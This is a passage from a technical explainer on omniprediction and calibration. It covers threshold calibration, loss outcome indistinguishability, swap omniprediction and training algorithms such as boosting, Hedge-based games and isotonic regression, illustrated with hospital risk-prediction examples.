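Calibration makes the shared predictor's swap free, but it is more than the swap needs. The planner treats when p(x) is above θ, so the weight Δℓ(k_ℓ(p(x))) is 1 − θ for patients at or below the cut-off and −θ for patients above it. We can write this as 1[p(x) ≤ θ] − θ, where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The cost of the swap is then

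E[1[p(x) ≤ θ]·(y − p(x))] − θ·E[y − p(x)]

Only the total error among patients at or below the cut-off and the total error over all patients affect the planner. Both are zero if the predictor satisfies threshold calibration, meaning that, for every threshold, it is unbiased on the patients at or below that threshold. This covers the total over all patients because a threshold of 1 includes everyone.

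Keeping the total error small at or below every threshold is a much weaker requirement than keeping the calibration error small. Suppose a predictor gives 100 different values, each to 1% of patients, and the true event rate is alternately 0.05 above and 0.05 below the predicted one. The calibration error, the average size of this gap, is 0.05. But the errors of neighbouring values cancel, so the total error at or below any threshold is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. No planner loses more than that from the swap, because a planner treats all patients on the same side of the cut-off alike.

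Covering users with other losses takes two more facts. First, any loss becomes proper after post-processing. For a loss ℓ, we can define a new loss on predictions, ℓ′(v, y) = ℓ(k_ℓ(v), y). If the true probability is v, then k_ℓ(v) is by definition the best action, so no other prediction has a lower expected loss than v. For example, the absolute loss |a − y| isn't proper, but post-processing turns it into the doctor's loss.

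The other fact is the mixture representation of proper losses, which explained earlier why log loss and squared loss favour different users. Gibbs and Tibshirani take it from 2016 work by Ehm and colleagues. Write ℓ_θ for the planner's loss with cut-off θ. For a proper loss ℓ there are non-negative weights μ on the cut-offs such that

ℓ(p, y) = ∫ ℓ_θ(p, y) dμ(θ)

The representation requires ℓ(0, 0) = ℓ(1, 1) = 0, so a certain and correct prediction has zero loss. If a loss doesn't meet this condition, we can subtract ℓ(y, y), which depends only on the outcome and so doesn't change how predictions compare. The representation also requires a technical condition on which value the loss takes at a jump.

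Squared loss has a constant weight of 2 on every cut-off. If p = 0.3 and the event doesn't happen, each planner with a cut-off θ below 0.3 has raised a false alarm and loses θ. The integral of 2θ from 0 to 0.3 is 0.09, which is the squared loss, 0.3². In general, the weights add up to ℓ(0, 1) + ℓ(1, 0), the loss from being certain and wrong in each direction, so for losses between 0 and 1 the total is at most 2. If the swap raises every planner's loss by at most ε, it raises any such loss by at most 2ε. The same argument applies to excess losses against a rule that outputs probabilities, so testing a predictor on planners with different cut-offs also tests it, up to a factor of 2, on all proper losses in this range.

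Okoroafor and colleagues turned this into an exact equivalence. They measure threshold calibration by giving the errors a weight of +1 at or below a threshold and −1 above it, and taking the largest average over all thresholds. Then, over all losses with values between −1 and 1,

threshold calibration error ≤ largest cost of the predictor's swap ≤ 2 × threshold calibration error

So threshold calibration is sufficient and, up to the factor of 2, necessary for this swap to change everyone's expected loss only slightly. If the threshold calibration error is at most ε, and the errors have a correlation of at most ε with every Δℓ(h(x)), the predictor is an omnipredictor with tolerance 3ε. The swap contributes 2ε for the predictor and ε for the benchmark rule. Full calibration would also suffice, but learning it alongside multiaccuracy takes more data.

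### Which losses the guarantee covers

The predictor's swap places no restriction on the losses beyond keeping them bounded. The benchmark rule's swap is different, because no post-processing turns h(x) into a well-behaved prediction. The functions Δℓ(h(x)) can be more complicated than the rules in H, and the richer the family of losses, the more of them there are. Okoroafor and colleagues list what is sufficient for several families:

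| Losses | Functions that must be uncorrelated with the errors |
|---|---|
| Losses of generalised linear models | h(x) |
| Convex, with a bounded rate of change | max(0, h(x) − t), for t on a fine grid |
| Any with a bounded rate of change | whether h(x) ≤ t, for t on a fine grid |
| Proper, or of bounded variation | whether h(x) ≤ t, for every t |

Generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, have losses of the form g(a) − y·a, with g convex. Δℓ(a) is therefore −a, so multiaccuracy for H itself is enough. For logistic regression the action is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which becomes infinite when p is 0 or 1. The 2023 paper by Gopalan and colleagues avoids this by capping the log-odds, which slightly reduces accuracy.

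The same paper reports a small test on synthetic data, in which the cases with y = 1 follow the same clustered distribution as the others, shifted by one unit. The researchers alternated linear regression on the remaining errors with isotonic regression, to get a predictor that was roughly calibrated and multiaccurate. They compared it with linear models that they had fitted separately for each of four losses. With two clusters in two dimensions, the results were:

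| Loss | Shared predictor | Linear model for that loss | Linear regression, post-processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Absolute | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Log | 0.635 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

The shared predictor was close to the specialised models on three of the losses and about 7% worse on exponential loss. Linear regression, fitted once for squared loss, did badly on absolute loss and had twice the log loss of the specialised model. These data are simple and plentiful, so the test supports the theory but doesn't show how well the method would work on hospital records.

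For convex losses outside the generalised linear family, the original theorem can require less than the proof with simulated outcomes, because it needs multicalibration only for H itself. For the loss |a − y|⁴/4, Δℓ is a cubic polynomial, so the proof with simulated outcomes also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with h² and h³. The 2023 paper constructs a perfectly multicalibrated predictor, which is therefore an omnipredictor for this loss. However, the gap between a rule's loss and the predictor's differs by at least 4/9 between the simulated and the real hospital, so the predictor does not satisfy loss OI. Loss OI is therefore sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary.

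Bounded variation is the broadest condition in the list of loss families. A loss has bounded variation if the rises and falls of Δℓ(a) add up to a finite total as the action a goes from 0 to 1. Okoroafor and colleagues cap this total at 2 for losses with values between −1 and 1. Any such function is a constant plus a weighted sum of steps, with weights that add up to the total. If the errors are nearly uncorrelated with each step, as the last row of the list requires, they are also nearly uncorrelated with the sum. The class includes all bounded convex losses, all bounded proper losses, and all losses with a bounded rate of change.

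This condition excludes losses for which Δℓ, the difference that the event makes to the loss, keeps reversing direction so that its total movement is infinite. For example, if the action is a dose, Δℓ might swing up and down ever faster as the dose approaches some value. No fixed number of steps can reproduce such a loss. A loss with many reversals but a finite total can still be handled, though the tolerance grows in proportion to the total. It is hard to think of a real medical decision whose loss has infinite total movement.

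If the benchmark rules have only yes-or-no outputs, even these losses are covered. Because h(x) then takes only two values, any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of h(x), and multiaccuracy for H is enough. The 2023 paper by Gopalan and colleagues proves that a predictor with calibration error α and multiaccuracy error α for such a class has a tolerance of at most 4α, for every loss with Δℓ between −1 and 1. Decision trees are almost as convenient, because applying Δℓ to a tree's output only changes the labels on its leaves and gives another tree of the same size. Linear scores are harder, because the functions of a linear score include every rule that thresholds it, and finding such a rule that correlates with the errors can be much harder than finding a linear score that does.

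## Does the shared predictor have to be calibrated?

A predictor that is calibrated and multiaccurate is an omnipredictor, but this doesn't imply that every omnipredictor has both properties. Most algorithms for omniprediction aim for some version of them. The 2026 algorithm of Noarov and Roth, for example, uses threshold calibration and multiaccuracy. If omniprediction requires less, such algorithms may enforce stronger conditions than necessary. Gibbs and Tibshirani found a tension between full calibration and multiaccuracy, and proved that achieving both can take more data than omniprediction does.

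Casacuberta and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated or multiaccurate, and can even get the overall rate of the event wrong. Loss OI, which is stronger than omniprediction, does require a form of calibration and a form of multiaccuracy.

### Moving predictions towards the true risks

Suppose half of the hospital's patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have 0.5, and H contains only rules that treat all patients alike. The lazy predictor, which gives everyone 0.3, is then a perfect omnipredictor for every loss. If the hospital corrects the prediction for the high-risk half to 0.5 but leaves the low-risk half at 0.3, the average prediction rises to 0.4. That implies 400 events per 1,000 patients, but only 300 happen.

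Yet no user is worse off than before. The planner with θ = 0.2 still arranges follow-up for everyone, and the doctor still intervenes for no one. A planner with θ = 0.4 used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk half, which cuts their loss from 0.18 to 0.13. The actuary's loss falls from 0.21 to 0.19. So the new predictor is also a perfect omnipredictor, although its average prediction is wrong by a third.

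Casacuberta and colleagues proved a general version of this. If q is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε, and a predictor r has r(x) between q(x) and p*(x), or equal to one of them, for every patient, then r is also an omnipredictor with tolerance ε for the same losses and the same H.

The proof represents proper losses by concave functions, but the reason is easier to see with planners. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.6 and q gives 0.3. Planners with cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.6 wrongly leave this patient untreated. If r gives 0.45, only planners with cut-offs between 0.45 and 0.6 make that mistake, and no planner makes a new one. Every post-processed loss is a weighted mixture of planners' losses, so no user's expected loss is higher with r than with q. The losses of the rules in H stay the same.

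Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) had already used this kind of argument against calibration in *U-Calibration*, with a constant forecast as the benchmark. In their example, an event happens on half of all days and the forecaster always announces 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated. Shifting each day's forecast towards the outcome, by a different amount each day and never by more than 0.001, doesn't increase any proper loss. But no two forecasts are now equal, so each pool contains a single day, on which the event either happens or doesn't, and the calibration error jumps from 0 to about 1/2. The average forecast barely changes here, whereas in the hospital example it is off by 0.1.

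### How far off the average can be

Let D be the average distance between an omnipredictor q and p*. Part of D comes from patients whose risk q overestimates and the rest from patients whose risk it underestimates, so one of these groups must account for at least D/2. If we keep q's predictions for that group and correct all the others to p*, the result lies between q and p*, so it is also an omnipredictor. Its remaining errors all point the same way and can't cancel, so its average prediction is off by at least D/2. In the hospital above, D is 0.2 and the average is off by 0.1.

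To make the error large, we need an omnipredictor that is far from p*. Casacuberta and colleagues get one from a yes-or-no function f that is hard for H, meaning that for every h in H

|E[h(x)·(f(x) − 1/2)]| ≤ ε

Suppose the event happens exactly when f(x) = 1. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 has only one pool, and its errors there are nearly uncorrelated with every rule in H, so it is multicalibrated with error ε. By the original 2021 theorem, it is an omnipredictor for convex losses with a bounded rate of change, with a tolerance proportional to ε. But p* is always 0 or 1, so D is 1/2. Therefore, some omnipredictor has an average that is off by at least 1/4.

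Suppose a patient's record lists ten yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally common, and the event happens when an odd number of them are present. Let H contain ten rules, one for each feature. None of these rules is correlated with the event. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 for patients with an odd number of features and 1/2 for the rest. Each prediction lies between 1/2 and p*, so the predictor is a perfect omnipredictor for these losses and this H. Its average prediction is 3/4, but the event's true rate is 1/2.

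The result extends to all losses of bounded variation, and so to all proper losses, if f is also hard for the rules that compare some h(x) with a threshold. If every rule in H has a short description and there are enough different records, a counting argument shows that a hard function exists. Showing that some hard function is also easy to compute requires unproven assumptions from complexity theory, though weaker ones than cryptography relies on.

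Still, the construction replaces some predictions with the true risks, which no hospital knows. The definition permits an error this large, but a trained omnipredictor won't necessarily have one. Anyone who needs the average to be right should check it separately.

Casacuberta and colleagues also suggest that algorithms built on loss OI "might be sacrificing efficiency", since omnipredictors are more plentiful than predictors that satisfy loss OI. There is little room to improve how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, because the method of Okoroafor and colleagues, which aims at threshold calibration and multiaccuracy, is already lossless. The lower bound of Gibbs and Tibshirani doesn't contradict this, because it concerns full calibration, measured by the average size of the error within pools. Any saving is more likely to be in computation.

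### Why loss OI does require calibration

Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2023 that loss OI holds if neither the predictor's loss nor any rule's loss changes much between the real and the simulated hospital. It was less clear whether loss OI requires this, because both losses might change by the same amount without changing the gap between them.

Casacuberta and colleagues rule this out with a neutral action, an action whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome. For squared loss, the neutral action is to report 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/4 whether or not the event happens. Suppose H contains the rule "always take the neutral action" and loss OI holds with tolerance α.

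1. The neutral rule has exactly the same loss in both hospitals, because outcomes don't affect it. The gap between its loss and the predictor's loss changes by at most α, so the predictor's own loss changes by at most α.
2. Any other rule's loss is the predictor's loss plus the gap between them. Each of these changes by at most α, so the rule's loss changes by at most 2α.

The previous section showed that keeping the first change small is a form of calibration, and that keeping the second small is multiaccuracy for the functions Δℓ(h(x)). So loss OI is equivalent to the two conditions together, up to constant factors.

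The predictor that gives the two halves of the hospital 0.3 and 0.5 fails this test. The actuary's loss from using it is 0.23 in the simulated hospital and 0.19 in the real one. Always reporting 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25 in both, so the predictor improves on that by 0.02 in the simulated hospital and 0.06 in the real one.

Neither of a planner's two actions is neutral, but we can make treating neutral by adding θ to the planner's loss whenever the event happens, whatever the planner did. This doesn't change how the actions compare. Treating now has loss θ whether or not the event happens, and not treating has loss 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Applying the first step to the rule "treat everyone" then shows that the total error among untreated patients, whose predictions are at or below θ, is at most α. If loss OI holds for planners with every cut-off, the predictor must therefore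 satisfy threshold calibration. The same adjustment works for other losses, and the result fails only for degenerate ones, such as a loss that is the same for every action.

### When the loss can depend on the prediction

Some users' losses depend on the prediction itself. Suppose the hospital moves every patient with a prediction above 0.5 to a specialist ward, where a false alarm has a higher loss than elsewhere. The planner then has one loss for some pools and another for the rest. Ordinary omniprediction doesn't cover this case because it is defined for users with a single loss for all patients.

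Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, defined a stronger guarantee that does, called swap omniprediction. Once the predictor is fixed, an opponent may choose a loss ℓ_v and a rule h_v separately for each pool v. The predictor must satisfy

average over v of E[ℓ_v(k_{ℓ_v}(v), y) | p(x) = v] ≤ average over v of E[ℓ_v(h_v(x), y) | p(x) = v] + ε

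for every such choice. The name comes from online learning, where a forecaster has low "swap regret" if replacing each forecast by some other fixed response would have gained little.

For convex losses with bounded slopes, a predictor is provably a swap omnipredictor if and only if it satisfies a stricter version of multicalibration, in which the worst rule can differ from pool to pool. The error tolerances for the two properties can differ by a power. The stricter version makes little practical difference, since the standard algorithms already achieve it.

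Multicalibration implies swap omniprediction because the proof of the original theorem treats each pool separately, so the pools need not share a loss or a rule. For the converse, suppose that in pool v some rule c, with values between −1 and 1, has a correlation of α with the errors. Replacing the prediction v by v + α·c(x) then lowers the squared loss in that pool by at least α². So if a predictor isn't multicalibrated, the opponent can beat it on the actuary's squared loss. In particular, a swap omnipredictor must be calibrated if H contains the constant rules. With the predictions 0.3 and 0.5, an opponent would report 0.1 for the pool at 0.3 and cut its squared loss by 0.04.

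Calibration and multiaccuracy together are not enough for the swap guarantee. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold give an example with two features, A and B, whose four combinations are equally common:

| Patient has | True risk | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/8 |
| only A | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| only B | 1 | 7/8 |
| both | 3/4 | 7/8 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are uncorrelated with both A and B. They satisfy loss OI for the losses of generalised linear models, so no single linear rule has a lower loss. But A raises the risk by 1/4 in the lower pool and lowers it by 1/4 in the upper one. Fitting a separate linear rule in each pool recovers the true risks and improves the squared loss by (1/8)², or 1/64, so the predictor is not a swap omnipredictor. Conversely, the multicalibrated predictor that fails loss OI for the fourth-power loss is a swap omnipredictor.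 So neither property implies the other.

### Knowing the loss in advance

Users often want to know beforehand how much they will lose. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) distinguish two things a decision maker wants from a predictor. One is that no other way of using the predictions would work better, and the other is an accurate estimate of the loss before outcomes are known. They point out that outcomes often arrive late or never, for instance when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

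Omniprediction compares the user's loss with that of the rules in H, but it doesn't guarantee that the user can accurately estimate their loss from the predictions. The table shows four predictors for the two-halves hospital, all of which are perfect omnipredictors when H contains only rules that treat all patients alike. The last two columns give the loss that a planner with θ = 0.2 would calculate from the predictions and the planner's actual loss.

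| Prediction for low-risk half | Prediction for high-risk half | Average prediction | Calculated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The difference matters when the planner has an option outside H. Suppose a contractor offers to take over the whole follow-up programme at an average loss of 0.13 per patient. A planner using the predictor in the second row would calculate a loss of 0.12 and decline, but would actually lose 0.14. The planner still does as well as the best rule in H, but can't rely on the predictions to estimate the loss. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't add up an omnipredictor's outputs to decide how many beds it needs unless it has checked that they are right on average.

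Calibration fixes this by making every user's calculated average loss correct. The converse holds for yes-or-no outcomes. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that if the calculated loss is exactly right for planners with every cut-off, the predictor must be calibrated.

A predictor can be right about one user's loss and still be badly calibrated. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call the neutral point of a loss a blind spot, and for squared loss that point is 1/2. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 implies a squared loss of 1/4, and the actuary's loss is 1/4 even if the event never happens.

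A calibrated predictor's calculated loss is right on average over all patients, but it can be too low for one group and too high for another. For squared loss, the calculated loss for a patient with prediction p is p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues studied when a second model, trained to predict the loss from the patient's record, can improve on these estimates. They proved that it can only if the predictor violates multicalibration, and that such a violation can be used to build a better loss estimate, except near blind spots. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the predictor's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups with higher calibration error. Because the result depends on the second model's inputs, a hospital that adds doctors' observations to the record may be able to improve on the loss estimates of a predictor that is multicalibrated for the original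 features.

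## How is such a predictor trained?

A hospital can estimate a predictor's errors from past records, so it can check whether the predictor is multiaccurate and calibrated and repair it if not. One family of algorithms repeats these repairs until no more are needed. Others compare the shared predictor with specialised models on each user's loss and adjust it until no user would do much better with one of them.

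### Repairing errors one at a time

The repair method is a form of boosting, a standard technique that builds a good model by adding many small corrections to a crude one. The version in the 2023 paper by Gopalan and colleagues alternates between two kinds of repair:

1. Start with any predictor, such as one that gives every patient the average risk.
2. Search H for a rule h whose correlation with the errors, c = E[h(x)·(y − p(x))], exceeds a tolerance α in absolute value. If there is one, add c·h(x) to every prediction, and cap the results at 0 and 1.
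3. Recalibrate by replacing each prediction with the event rate among the patients who received it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no such rule and recalibration changes almost nothing.

Either repair can undo part of the other, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. It does, because both repairs lower the squared loss. For step 2,

E[(y − p − c·h)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2c·E[h·(y − p)] + c²·E[h²] ≤ E[(y − p)²] − c²

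since E[h·(y − p)] is c and h lies between −1 and 1. Capping only moves predictions closer to the outcomes. Recalibration lowers the squared loss by the average squared gap between the predictions and the event rates, which is at least the square of the calibration error. A predictor that gives everyone the average risk has a squared loss of at most 1/4, and no squared loss is negative. With α = 0.05, each repair of an error above the tolerance removes at least 0.0025, so there can be at most 100 of them.

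The three-group hospital, with risks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, needs only four. For a yes-or-no rule, the algorithm can take a larger step and shift the treated patients by their average error:

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the average risk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| Raise group 1 by 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.197 |
| Recalibrate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.180 |
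| Raise groups 1 and 2 by 0.067 | 0.967 | 0.367 | 0.3 | 0.177 |
| Recalibrate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.165 |

The third row is the doctor's recalibrated model from earlier. Recalibrating it again would change nothing, but its errors are still correlated with the rule "treat groups 1 and 2", so the search over H lets the algorithm continue.

To reach multicalibration instead, the algorithm searches within each pool and corrects one pool at a time. This takes many more searches, whereas adding calibration to multiaccuracy takes few more. In theory, each round of corrections should use fresh records so that the algorithm doesn't correct for noise it has already fitted. When Gibbs and Tibshirani implemented the 2023 algorithm, they found that this would leave only a handful of records per round, so they used all the data in every round.

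### Answering the worst-off user

Boosting is designed to reach full calibration, which takes more data than omniprediction needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani describe a method that works with the losses directly. Every proper loss is a mixture of planners' losses, so the predictor only has to serve planners with different cut-offs. They take m evenly spaced cut-offs, θ_i = (i − 1/2)/m, and let the predictor output only multiples of 1/m. Ignoring the cut-offs in between adds at most 1/m to the worst excess loss, if adding a constant to a rule in H gives another rule in H. The hospital uses part of its data to fit the best rule in H for each of the m cut-offs. With n records left over, m is about √n.

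The remaining task is to combine the m specialised rules into one predictor, and the method treats this as a game between two players. One player puts weights on the planners, and the other answers with a prediction. The hospital goes through the remaining patients one by one:

1. Start with equal weights q_i on all m planners.
2. For the next patient, choose a prediction for which the weighted average of the planners' excess losses, compared with their own specialised rules, is at most zero in expectation whether or not the event happens.
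3. Look up the outcome. Multiply each planner's weight by exp(η × that planner's excess loss on this patient), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Step 3 is the Hedge update, a standard method from online learning. It shifts weight towards planners for whom the shared predictor has done worse than their own rule. The constant η sets how fast the weights change.

Step 2 asks for a prediction that is safe against both outcomes, and we can prove that one exists with a minimax argument. Suppose the predictor knew the patient's true risk r. Because the planners' losses are proper, reporting r, rounded to the grid, would be at least as good for every planner as the planner's own rule. The weighted excess loss would then be at most zero, whatever the weights. The predictor doesn't know r, but both sides can randomise in this game, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of moves doesn't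 matter. Since there is a good answer to every r, there is also a single lottery over predictions that is good against all r at once.

Take two planners, with cut-offs 0.25 and 0.75 and weights 0.4 and 0.6, and a predictor that can output 0, 0.5 or 1. For some patient, the specialised rule for 0.25 recommends no treatment, while the rule for 0.75 recommends treatment. No single probability agrees with both. The answer is a lottery that gives 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3:

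- If the event doesn't happen, the planners' weighted loss is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. Their own rules would lose 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.
- If it does happen, the weighted loss is 0.6 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.1. Their own rules would lose 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

The lottery is better by 0.2 in both cases. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that the best answer always mixes at most two neighbouring values, which makes it quick to compute. The mixture gives the planners who treat the same total weight as the specialised rules that recommend treatment, which is 0.6 here. A shared prediction always gives the "treat" decisions to the planners with the lowest cut-offs, for whom false alarms do the least harm. This is why it can't do worse than the specialised rules on the weighted average.

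Suppose the event doesn't happen. The planner with cut-off 0.25 has lost 0.25 more than with the specialised rule, and the other planner has lost 0.5 less. With η = 0.1, the weights move from 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.418 and 0.582, so the next prediction favours the first planner slightly more. Hedge ensures that, over n patients, the worst-off planner's average excess loss exceeds the weighted average by at most a term of order √(log m / n). Since the weighted average is never above zero, every planner does nearly as well as with a specialised rule.

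By then the hospital has gone through n sets of weights. To get a fixed procedure for new patients, it keeps them all, draws one set at random for each new patient and runs the lottery those weights produce. Each set of weights depends only on earlier patients, so the next patient was a fair test of it, and the average result carries over to new patients. The drawbacks are that the predictor has to randomise and that computing the full lottery for one patient requires solving n small problems.

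Okoroafor and colleagues use a similar game but replace the planners' excess losses with the conditions from earlier sections. They put weights on the thresholds of threshold calibration and on the multiaccuracy tests. Their method must handle all of H during the game, whereas Gibbs and Tibshirani finish searching H before the game starts.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains a simpler way to choose each prediction. The method uses a list of test functions Φ(x, p), such as the values h(x) of several rules, and keeps a running total V of the past values of (y − p)·Φ(x, p). For a new patient, S(p) is the dot product of Φ(x, p) and V. The method predicts 1 if S(1) is at least 0, and 0 if S(0) is at most 0. Otherwise, it finds a p with S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.

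With this choice, (y − p)·S(p) is never positive, whatever the outcome, so the squared length of V grows by at most M² per patient, where M is the largest possible length of Φ. After T patients, the average error weighted by any one test function is at most M/√T. If the only test function is the constant 1, a version of the method predicts that each outcome will match the previous one. Its average forecast is within 1/T of the event's actual frequency, but the forecasts are only as informative as the tests. The tests must also change continuously with p, which rules out the sharp thresholds of threshold calibration.

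### Settling contradictions between specialised models

Gibbs and Tibshirani also found a way to combine the specialised rules without a lottery. Consider their earlier example, in which people with a measurement of 0.05, 0.45 or 0.85 have risks of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The best linear rules for the cut-offs 0.35 and 0.75 give these recommendations:

| Measurement | Rule for 0.35 | Rule for 0.75 | Shared prediction |
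|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | don't treat | treat | contradiction |
| 0.45 | treat | treat | above 0.75 |
| 0.85 | treat | don't treat | between 0.35 and 0.75 |

Only people with a measurement of 0.05 get contradictory recommendations. For them, the method uses the event rate in the data, which is about 0.3 with enough records. That rate is below both cut-offs, so the shared prediction is below 0.35 and neither planner treats them. Both planners make the same decisions as they would with p*.

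Apart from sampling error, following the data in this way can't hurt either planner. Each specialised rule treats either everyone in the contradictory group or no one, and by the cost-threshold rule, predicting the group's event rate leads each planner to the better of these two options. Sampling error can put the estimated rate on the wrong side of a cut-off, but with n records this raises a planner's loss by at most about 1/√n.

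With m rules instead of two, there can be up to 2^m combinations of recommendations, too many to estimate an event rate for each. The method therefore merges neighbouring cut-offs in pairs, then merges the resulting predictors in pairs until one remains. With 10,000 records for this stage, it would use 64 cut-offs and need 63 merges in six rounds.

Each merge combines a predictor for a set of low cut-offs with a predictor for a set of higher ones. It starts with the high predictor's values for everyone. It then sets θ to the highest of the low cut-offs and finds the patients whom the low predictor puts at or below θ but the high predictor puts above all the low cut-offs. If these patients' event rate is above θ, the high prediction is right for the planner who uses θ, and the merge moves on to the next lower cut-off. If the rate is below θ, the merge gives these patients the low predictor's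 values. This also settles the cut-offs it has already checked, because they are higher than θ and so the rate is below them too.

The change may hurt a planner with a higher cut-off, because the event may be common among the few patients with the highest predictions. The merge then works upwards through the high cut-offs in the same way and restores the high predictor's values where the data support them. It checks each cut-off at most once. The resulting predictor doesn't need to randomise.

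### Recalibrating a model that already exists

The option that takes the least work is to keep an existing model and only adjust its scores. Isotonic regression, a standard way to do this, uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955. The algorithm sorts the patients by score and starts with each one as a separate pool, with an event rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a pool's event rate is at least as high as that of the next pool up, it merges the two. It stops when the rates rise from each pool to the next, and each patient's prediction is their pool's event rate.

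For example, six patients in order of score might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second patient's rate of 1 is above the third's rate of 0, so the two merge into a pool with rate 1/2. The fourth patient's rate of 0 is below 1/2, so that patient joins the pool and its rate falls to 1/3. The last two patients also merge. The predictions are 0 for the first patient, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two.

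Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that the result is an omnipredictor for every proper loss, but only relative to a narrow benchmark class, the non-decreasing functions of the same score. For each proper loss, it does at least as well on the sample as any function in that class and, with enough records, nearly as well on new patients.

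None of the merges raises the lowest loss that a non-decreasing function can achieve. Suppose the lower pool has event rate a, the upper pool has event rate b, and a is at least b. A non-decreasing function predicts u for the lower pool and v for the upper pool, with u at most v. If v is at most a, raising u to v moves the lower pool's prediction closer to its event rate. If u is at least b, lowering v to u does the same for the upper pool. Otherwise, u is below b and v is above a, so giving both pools a value between b and a moves both predictions closer to their event rates. Moving a prediction towards the true rate never raises a proper loss, so some optimal function gives the two pools the same value. Once the merging stops, the pools' event rates are in increasing order, so the best prediction for each pool is its own event rate.

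This guarantee doesn't cover rules that use the record differently. So in the example with two measurements, isotonic regression on the doctor's score doesn't help the planner, who needs a different score.

Isotonic regression can also lose information in the score. In the earlier example, the measurement takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1, each for a third of the patients, with risks of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. Isotonic regression merges the upper two groups and predicts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The planner with θ = 0.2 then treats both upper groups, at a loss of 0.107. Uniform-mass binning divides the scores into bins with equal numbers of patients and predicts each bin's event rate. With three bins, it would find the true risks and cut the loss to 0.073. Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that binning performs nearly as well as any function of the score whose values exceed any given cut-off on at most r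 separate intervals. This guarantee requires more data than the one for isotonic regression.

They also found a limit to how far the benchmark can widen. If the rivals are all the functions of the score that change at a bounded rate, no finite number of records is enough to distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that some such function would improve substantially for some user.

Weaker forms of calibration are easier to check but can mislead users. Smooth calibration requires the errors to be uncorrelated only with functions of the prediction that change at a bounded rate. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of the patients will have the event and half won't. The predictor gives 0.5 − ε to those who will and 0.5 + ε to those who won't. The smooth calibration error is at most ε, because a function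 that changes slowly has nearly the same value at both predictions. But a doctor who treats only patients with predictions above 0.5 gets every decision wrong. Replacing each prediction p with 1 − p would make every decision right. Threshold calibration detects the problem, because every prediction at or below 0.5 − ε is too low.

The paper's remedy is to add uniform random noise between −σ and σ to every prediction before anyone acts on it. The excess loss is then at most a constant times σ + s/σ, where s is the smooth calibration error, and setting σ = √s makes this of order √s. But this bound only compares against rivals that are functions of equally noisy predictions. In the example, the noise makes the two predictions hard to tell apart, so the doctor is wrong about half the time instead of always, and the noisy rivals do no better.

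### What the search costs and how large the predictor gets

Apart from recalibration, these methods all need a routine that searches H, and whether they are practical usually depends on how much computation the search takes. An empirical-risk routine returns the rule with the lowest loss on a sample, while the weak learner described earlier only has to return a useful one. For yes-or-no rules, the search in the repair method is an ordinary classification problem. Patients who had the event are labeled "treat" with weight 1 − p(x), and the others are labeled "don't treat" with weight p(x). The rule with the lowest weighted classification error is the one most correlated with the predictor's errors.

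The search is much harder when it has to include thresholded rules, as it must to cover all proper losses. Hu, Tian and Yang (2024) note in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even the weak version of the search when h is a linear score. Gibbs and Tibshirani used mixed-integer optimisation to solve the problem exactly for one measurement and 500 cases, but this can become very slow with many features. The losses of generalised linear models need only the linear scores, and the search is then trivial because the best weights are proportional to E[x·(y − p(x))], a simple average over the records.

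The predictor can also be large. Converting an online game directly into a fixed predictor can require storing a weight for every rule in H. Okoroafor and colleagues avoid this by drawing one rule per round. Their final predictor is a random mixture of rules from H with simple post-processing, and the number of rules grows only polynomially in 1/ε. The direct ensembling method needs about √n specialised rules and a record of how each merge resolved contradictions. With 64 cut-offs, a hospital would evaluate 64 rules for each new patient.

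### How many linear scores are enough

For generalised linear models, Hu and colleagues found an algorithm that is fast and easy to describe. A single-index model computes one weighted sum of the features, w·x, and turns it into a probability with a non-decreasing curve, called the link. Their algorithm builds on the Isotron, an older method for fitting such models:

1. Start with some weights w and compute the score w·x for every patient.
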